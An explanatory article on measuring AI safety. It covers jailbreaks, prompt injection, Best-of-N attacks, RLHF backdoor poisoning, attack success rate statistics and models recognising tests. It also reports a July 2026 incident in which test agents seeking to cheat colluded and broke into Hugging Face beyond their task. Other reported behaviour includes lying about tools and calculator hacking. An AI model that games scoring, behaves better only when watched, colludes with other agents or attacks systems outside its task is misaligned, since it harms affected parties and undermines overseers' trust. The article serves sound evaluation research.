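# Worst-case robustness and average-case behaviour as definitions of AI safety

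## What separates a model that usually behaves well from one that cannot be made to misbehave?

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests that could lead to harm. There are two ways to measure how well this training worked. Average-case safety is how rarely the model does harm over the requests or tasks it ordinarily receives. Worst-case safety, or adversarial robustness, is how well it avoids harm when someone searches for inputs that cause it. A model can behave almost perfectly with its everyday users and still comply with harmful requests every time from a person who has found the right wording.

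### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, mostly from the internet, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers then train it further, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they rated highly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a survey of the research, that human feedback can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed.

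*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's older models learned to either comply in full or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This approach proved brittle. The model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused when the researchers asked for the same information in wording that sounded a little more like wrongdoing.

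OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5. The model first writes answers with the content policy in its prompt, another model filters out the unsafe ones, and the developers train the model to give the remaining answers without seeing the policy. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, each answer gets a score for safety, *s*, and one for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. The reward is therefore zero for a clearly dangerous answer, however helpful, and low for a useless one, however safe. Including helpfulness in the reward discourages over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be harmless but useless.

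A model's safeguards are all the measures that block harmful help, including refusal training. Filters scan requests and answers, and the company monitors use and can ban accounts. Developers use these safeguards together so that one can catch what another misses.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In both cases the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who plants instructions in material the model reads. For example, an assistant that handles a person's email might open a stranger's message, follow the instructions hidden in it and leak private correspondence. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a user who jailbreaks a chatbot has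 no need to be stealthy, while an outsider may have to work under tighter constraints.

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons why refusal training leaves models open to attack. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can word a request so that the two aims conflict and helpfulness wins. The second is "mismatched generalization". Safety training draws on a much narrower range of text than the model's general abilities do, so the model may well understand a request in a form that safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) pursues this idea with compound attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model can resist individually may succeed in combination.

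### Accidents and opponents

Computer engineers had to distinguish ordinary failure from deliberate attack long before chatbots existed. *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) illustrates the difference with two imaginary computers. Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, and a reliable program has to work despite them. Satan's computer, a phrase Schneier takes from Anderson and Roger Needham, contains an intelligent adversary who repeatedly makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

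Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, apply the contrast to AI. The risk of accidents stays fairly stable once engineers have identified it, so with enough data they can estimate how often the common faults occur and reduce them, though a rare surprise may still get through. An opponent chooses the fault. If chance would trigger some failure once in a million uses, an attacker who controls the trigger can produce it every time, and the old frequency is no guide to what will happen. Qi and colleagues also defend safeguards that attackers can beat: RLHF and filters do reduce accidental harm, and a successful jailbreak does not cancel that benefit. (Some writers keep the word "safety" for accidents and use "security" for attacks, as *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) does, but usage varies.)

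No system withstands an opponent with unlimited powers, so a claim of worst-case safety needs a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have, and how much time and money they can spend. For example, the attacker might be a member of the public with an ordinary account, a week of free time and $1,000, who wants instructions for making a weapon. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a threat model is also what makes the claim scientific. Without one, a claim that a model is robust is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could alter the numbers inside the model.

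### The two definitions

Write *f* for the model together with its safeguards, *x* for a request and *f*(*x*) for the response. Let *h* be a harm indicator, which equals 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The average risk is then

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,h(x, f(x))\,\big]$$

Here *D* is the distribution of requests the model ordinarily receives, *x* ~ *D* means *x* is drawn at random from *D*, and 𝔼 means "take the average". So the average risk is the share of ordinary requests on which the model does harm. If the model does harm on three of every 100,000 requests, the average risk is 0.00003.

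The adversarial risk is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\big[\,\max_{a \in A}\, h(g, f(a(g)))\,\big]$$

In this formula, *g* is a harmful goal, such as getting the recipe for a particular toxin, and *G* is a distribution over such goals. An attack *a* turns the goal into an input, *a*(*g*), and *A* is the set of all attacks the threat model permits. The harm indicator compares the response with the original goal, even if the attack disguises the request. The "max" takes the worst result over all permitted attacks, so it equals 1 if any attack works. The adversarial risk is therefore the share of goals for which a permitted attack would work, whether or not anyone has found it.

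It is the maximum that makes this a worst-case measure. If the only permitted attack were to ask plainly, the formula would give an ordinary average over harmful requests. And even with the maximum in place an average remains, the one over goals. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, who set out the corresponding definitions for classifiers, distinguish it from a stricter "worst-case risk", the largest loss on any possible input. With a yes-or-no harm indicator that stricter figure would be 1 for every model with a single flaw anywhere, which would make it useless for telling models apart. (Language models also give varying replies to the same input. The indicator then becomes a probability, and the number of attempts starts to matter.)

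Average-case behaviour is easier to measure than worst-case behaviour. Carlini and colleagues say in their guide that averaging over a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand cases is often enough to estimate a mean. Such a sample is not enough to find the worst case, which requires searching an enormous space of inputs. Models read text in word fragments called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings just 20 tokens long.

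### What an attack success rate measures

What testers report in practice is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals that a judge counts as achieved by an attack. The judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as harmful. For *n* tested goals it comes to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{a \in T}\, J(g_i, f(a(g_i)))$$

where *T* is the set of attacks the testers actually tried and *J* is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The name is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out: it suggests a share of attacks, while the figure is a share of goals. They also insist on keeping the score apart from its estimand, the underlying quantity that testers want the score to estimate. Here the estimand is the adversarial risk.

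An ASR averages over goals, like an average-case measure, and takes a maximum over attacks, like a worst-case one, but only over the attacks in *T*. Since *T* is a subset of *A*, the ASR can never exceed the true adversarial risk. If permitted attacks can succeed for 90 goals out of 100 but the testers find successful attacks for only 12, they report an ASR of 12% when the true adversarial risk is 90%. Trying more attacks on the same goals can raise the ASR but never lower it.

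Uesato and colleagues describe such a score as "biased downwards" and show that the bias can be very large. One defence for image classifiers (programs that name what is in a picture) kept 75% accuracy on tampered images in the kind of test its designers used, but its accuracy fell to 0% under a stronger search.

The error is guaranteed to run in this direction only if the judge is correct and the sample of goals is fair. If the judge wrongly marks one in ten harmless replies as harmful, and each goal gets a single attempt, the measured attack success rate will be about 10% even for a model that no attack can break.

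In an extreme case, a model might refuse every harmful request in ordinary language but comply with any of them once the user adds one odd phrase. It would refuse all of ten thousand plainly worded harmful requests, and everyday traffic would not reveal the flaw because nobody types the phrase by accident. If testers then ran 500 known jailbreaks, none of which contained the phrase, they would report an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. These jailbreaks are static attacks, meaning that they are fixed in advance and not adjusted to the model's replies. Yet if the threat model lets users type anything, the adversarial risk is 1, because they could add the phrase to any harmful request. An adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted against the particular defence, would be more likely to find the phrase but could still miss it.

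Rando and Tramèr (2023) built such models in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They played a dishonest rater in the RLHF process, who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. RLHF uses a "reward model", a program that learns to imitate the raters. With 0.5% of the ratings corrupted, its accuracy at telling harmful answers from harmless ones fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Without the word, its accuracy held up even with 10% of the ratings corrupted, so conventional tests would have trouble noticing the flaw. Passing the flaw on to the finished chatbot was harder and required corrupting around 5% of the ratings, at least for the models they tried, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

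More random testing would not help much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. They see this as a reason to search for worst cases even where an attacker is unlikely, as with self-driving cars.

### From image classifiers to language models

Research on fooling machine-learning systems goes back at least to 2004, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the present line of work in 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and had a computer search for the smallest change that would alter the label. For every network and every image they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". On a standard set of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to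 make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas changes found by the search left none, though they were roughly a sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one network.

An obvious response is to train on the altered images, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a fast way to produce them for that purpose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a single objective:

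$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *θ* is the network's adjustable numbers, *δ* is a change to the image, *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, and *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker looks for the most damaging permitted change (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses *θ* so that even this change does little damage (the outer minimum). Training alternates between these two steps. The expression to the right of the "min" is the same average of a maximum as the adversarial risk above, with a graded loss in place of the harm indicator.

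Adversarial training worked only partly. Against the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their networks classified more than 89% of the handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the images in CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs. When Uesato and colleagues attacked several defences again a year later, adversarial training was the only one whose accuracy did not collapse.

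Language models were at first harder to attack automatically than image models, because text comes in discrete tokens and an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as one can a pixel. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried the best existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training, and succeeded at most 8% of the time. But the attacks also failed on test cases where the researchers knew, from brute-force search, that a working input existed. The low success rate therefore reflected weak attacks more than a robust model, and the researchers guessed that better attacks would be developed.

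A month after the June experiments, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an automated search that made Vicuna carry out 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. The June experiments had aimed at short toxic phrases, so their 8% success rate is not directly comparable with this 99%, but the result suggests that a low score can reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. The search needed full access to the model under attack, but the prompts it found also worked on commercial models without such access. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude.

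Those models are now outdated, and defences have improved since. But Bengio and colleagues estimated that prompt injections still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025 when the attacker had ten tries, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still called progress on worst-case robustness slow. The most recent evidence is more encouraging. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, testers automatically combined techniques from a catalogue of more than 60 common jailbreaks and used them to seek help with weapons and cyberattacks from the leading companies' flagship models. They found that the best safeguards, built through more than a year of work on layered defences, were imperfect but much more robust than earlier ones. A more inventive attacker might do better, since the tests relied on common techniques.

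## How is typical behaviour measured, and what does the figure leave out?

The average risk depends on *D*, the distribution of requests a model ordinarily receives. Nobody knows *D* exactly, especially before release, so developers average over a substitute. The choice of substitute can change the result by a factor of a hundred or more.

### What testers average over

The most direct method is to sample real traffic. The company draws conversations at random from its records, a judge (usually another model) labels the responses, and the share labelled harmful is used as an estimate of the average risk. This estimate reflects what users asked during the sampling period. It comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, and OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations.

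Developers can get a figure for a new model's typical behaviour before release by replaying old conversations. They cut each conversation off just after a user message and let the new model write the next reply. The figure is then an average over requests that people sent to the previous model.

Fixed test sets are more common. Testers collect plainly harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects, then count how often the model helps with the harmful ones and refuses the harmless ones. The average gives a request that users hardly ever make the same weight as one they make every day. Results also depend on the test setup. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that the company's chat product adds to each conversation than without them. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting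 because that is how most people use its models.

Some fixed prompt sets are deliberately hard. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, while in real use graders flagged 0.039% of its replies for hateful content. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in real traffic.

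Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by acting, for example by editing files or sending messages, need separate tests. Testers give them office work or programming and count the harmful actions. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models were given instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. These tasks involve no attacker, but the testers filled them with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items to invite mistakes, so the rates are averages over office work that is unusually easy to get wrong.

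### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

The replay method has had the most thorough public test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to study four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. An automated audit searched the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model then checked each reply for 20 known kinds, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see how far off the forecast had been.

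Even this average covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

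| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real traffic | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did well at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases, and the challenging prompts in 7. But on the researchers' main statistical test, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many of the rates barely changed.

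The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can probably fix. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Their forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

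Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its actions depend on files and services that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the testers want to forecast. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees this way. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. A case counted as serious if the agent did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

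### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose testers check *n* conversations and find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that the operation is safe. The rule works when *n* is above about 30.

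By this rule, 3,000 clean conversations put the upper bound at about 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 2,000 conversations would still produce 3,000 clean conversations 22% of the time. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean conversations, and at that rate a service with a billion conversations could still produce a thousand failures.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure, which is optimistic for misbehaviour nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new types more common than roughly 1 in 35,000, whereas the 3/*n* rule would have given 1 in 233,000. They found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. The method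 is of little use for much rarer failures, as Carlini and colleagues' calculation about random trials implies.

### When the sample stops resembling real use

A larger sample gives a tighter bound, but only for the distribution it came from, and that distribution changes after release. People find new uses for a model, companies connect it to new tools, and students come and go with the school year. Williams and colleagues found that the misbehaviour rate for a typical category varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison. They also warn that little can be learned from old conversations about a model with substantially new abilities, because users were not yet asking for the things it can now do.

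People who want to cause harm are a different problem, because they choose their inputs. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who wants help with a weapon, and that the model helps every time. This 100% failure rate on weapon requests adds only 0.00001 to the average risk, and a random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 97% chance of containing no such request. If word of a successful phrasing spreads, more people will use it, so the flaw itself changes *D*. Replaying old conversations is a poor way to detect this change, because the users in them were reacting to the old model's answers.

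### Tests that the model recognises

An average also misleads if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

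A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while it works. Statements that its alignment was being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating and 0.018% of real conversations. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a 2026 study of six models with public weights, found that all of them distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal layers.

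A model that can often tell when it is being tested could score much better than it behaves in real use. For example, a model might suspect a test in 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations. If it behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise did harm 1% of the time, its measured rate of harm would be 0.01% and its real rate 0.95%. A larger test set would make testers more confident in the measured rate without bringing it closer to the real one. Nobody has shown a distortion of that size in a current model, but OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

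Replays make models less likely to recognise a test, but they do not eliminate the problem. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which Astra or its predecessor had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This check misses any suspicions the models did not write down. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found awareness in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and its limited testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

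### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI models can cause serious harm without an attacker. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and agents joined in even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

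Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%. OpenAI also ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left out the usual filters because it wanted to measure the most they could do (OpenAI, 2026). Its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests either.

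The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT users would encounter such behaviour. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a model's propensity to break into surrounding systems can fall more than 100-fold when ChatGPT's standing instructions and software are in place. The figure is OpenAI's own, and the outside investigators did not examine how well the safeguards worked.

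Nobody could have foreseen the break-in from an average over public conversations, because the main model had no public users. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued after the incident that a misaligned model will do harm during training or internal testing, before any release. The 3/*n* rule would not have helped much either, because it assumes independent trials and these agents influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted "GO". Even many clean runs by isolated agents are therefore weak evidence about how agents behave when they can communicate.

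OpenAI later built a test with a decoy system outside the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on different simulated hacking challenges, with less reassuring results. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, these tests overstate the danger.

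## How does the number of attempts change an attack success rate?

A language model can give different replies to the same request, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Someone who gets a refusal can therefore ask again. If a model complies once in a hundred tries, a test with one try per goal will probably miss a flaw that a patient attacker will probably find. For this reason testers report ASR@K, the share of harmful goals achieved at least once within *K* attempts.

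### From one attempt to many

If each attempt at a single harmful goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The same expression gave the chance of a clean record in ordinary use, with users' conversations in place of an attacker's attempts. The attacker needs only one success, so the chance of achieving the goal is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a *p* of 1% becomes a chance of about 60% within 90 attempts.

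A test covers many goals, and each has its own probability *pᵢ*. The expected ASR@K is the average over all *n* of them:

$$\text{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,1-(1-p_i)^K\,\big]$$

When the number of attempts, *K*, is small and each goal's chance of success per attempt, *pᵢ*, is tiny, the attack success rate is roughly *K* times the average *pᵢ*, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the rate. As *K* grows without limit, the rate approaches the share of goals whose *pᵢ* is above zero, even slightly.

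The judge's mistakes build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful reply will have an ASR@100 of about 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 100 times each. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were counted 25 (50%), and one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, estimated about 42%. With one attempt per request, both automated judges had counted no successes. Repetition therefore seems to have exposed real failures, but the cruder judge reported twice as many as the better one.

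### Why the spread across goals matters

Two models can have similar average attack success rates but respond very differently to a persistent attacker. For example, model A might do harm on 2% of attempts, whatever the goal, while model B does harm on half of the attempts for 10% of goals and never for the rest.

| Attempts per goal | ASR, model A | ASR, model B | Chance on the worst goal, A | Chance on the worst goal, B |
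|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% | 9.6% | 97% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 18% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 87% | almost 100% |

A looks safer with one attempt, but B looks safer from the sixth attempt onwards, and the gap is very large at 100 attempts. Extra attempts add little against B because they mostly repeat successes on goals the attacker has already achieved. In general, for a given average *p*, any difference in vulnerability between goals lowers ASR@K.

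Yet at every budget, B's most vulnerable goal has a higher attack success rate than any of A's. ASR@K doesn't show this because it takes the worst result over attempts and then averages over goals. If the vulnerable tenth of B's goals included the most dangerous one, a developer might reasonably prefer A, at least if attackers could make only a few attempts.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. Having the model check each request before answering stopped 99.8% of single attempts, while a separate filter stopped 95.6%. If the failures had been spread evenly over the goals, the attack would have achieved about 18 goals against the self-check and 99 against the filter. It actually achieved 12 against the self-check and 10 against the filter, so the filter did slightly better over 100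 attempts despite stopping fewer single ones. A likely reason is that a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, so its failures are concentrated on a few goals. The self-check makes a fresh random decision each time, so an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

Tests of prompt injection show a similar spread. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Evidently, some cases resisted many more attempts than others, or the attempts were not independent.

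Attacks succeed less often against more recent models. In another Gray Swan test, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports success rates after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. If attempts are independent, a rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts is compatible with anything from 2% to about 13% at 100, depending on how much the chance of success varies between test cases. Not all developers publish enough results to narrow that range. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that Anthropic gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

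### Best-of-N sampling

The best-known demonstration that repeated attempts raise an attack's success rate is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with random superficial changes, until a reply was harmful. The attack needs only an ordinary customer's access. It succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's rate was only 0.6% when the researchers asked once, without changes, but reached 41% with 100 attempts. On GPT-4o, a run with 100 attempts cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. Automated judges make more false alarms as attempts accumulate, so the researchers read every reply that theirs had flagged.

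With 500 attempts on GPT-4o, randomly changing the request gave a success rate of 56%, 22 times the rate for repeating it unchanged. Luck also mattered, since a successful prompt produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again.

Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law:

$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Fitting this curve to the two Claude figures, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, gives about 62% at 1,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts still helps the attacker, but by less than the one before. For text requests, forecasts for 10,000 attempts based on the first 1,000 were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and tended to be too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

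The chance that all *K* attempts at a particular goal fail, (1 − *p*)ᴷ, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the power law to differences in *p* between goals. Attacks succeed on the easy goals early and leave the hard ones, so the average failure rate across goals declines more and more slowly. If enough goals have a *p* very close to zero, this average follows a power law.

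### Forecasting many attempts from a few

A full test with 1,000 attempts on each of 159 goals requires generating and judging 159,000 replies. Estimating each *pᵢ* from the success rate in 100 attempts and putting the estimates into the formula for ASR@K requires fewer replies, but the resulting forecasts are too low. If a goal has a *p* of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail and its *p* is estimated as zero. Yet 1,000 attempts would achieve that goal more than 99% of the time.

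Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a better method, SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the *pᵢ* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. They estimate both from the number of successes on each goal. A goal with no successes then counts as evidence of a low *p*, but not proof that *p* is zero.

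For large *N*, the goals that survive are mostly those with a *p* below about 1/*N*. Under a Beta distribution the share of such goals is proportional to *N*⁻ᵅ, and this leads to a simple rule for getting from a measured score at *n* attempts to a forecast at *N*:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose attackers achieve 60% of goals in 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3. With 1,000 attempts, the share of goals they fail to achieve would halve from 40% to 20%, so the forecast success rate is 80%. If *α* were 0.6, the forecast would be 90%. A small *α* means that many goals are very hard to achieve, so the success rate rises slowly with more attempts.

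Feng and colleagues tested SABER on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with three attacks and two judges. They used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In one case the true success rate was 92.6%, and SABER predicted 89.4% while the shortcut predicted 77.2%. Testers would have to estimate the fitted numbers again if the attack, model, judge or set of goals changed.

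The method also depends on the Beta assumption. A Beta distribution gives attacks on every goal some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. That forecast would be wrong for model B above, whose attack success rate never exceeds 10%.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested a forecast over a much longer range, with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 goals. The targets were two small open models, and the main version of the attack needed access to their internals. The exponent, which SABER treats as fixed, kept rising with more attempts, so the share of goals still unbroken fell faster than a power law predicts. Biroli replaced the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard goals. Forecasts of the unbroken share based on 100 attempts were then typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta version was off by 1.7 on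 one model and almost 2 on the other. Human review confirmed only 14% of the main judge's "harmful" verdicts, which is a serious weakness, but the new method also did better under stricter judging. For now, it seems reasonable to trust SABER for a tenfold extrapolation and to be wary of it for a hundredfold one.

Biroli's formula also reproduces the pattern in the example of models A and B. When two models have the same typical difficulty, the one whose difficulty varies more across goals is weaker against a few attempts but safer against very many.

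### Comparing attacks on equal terms

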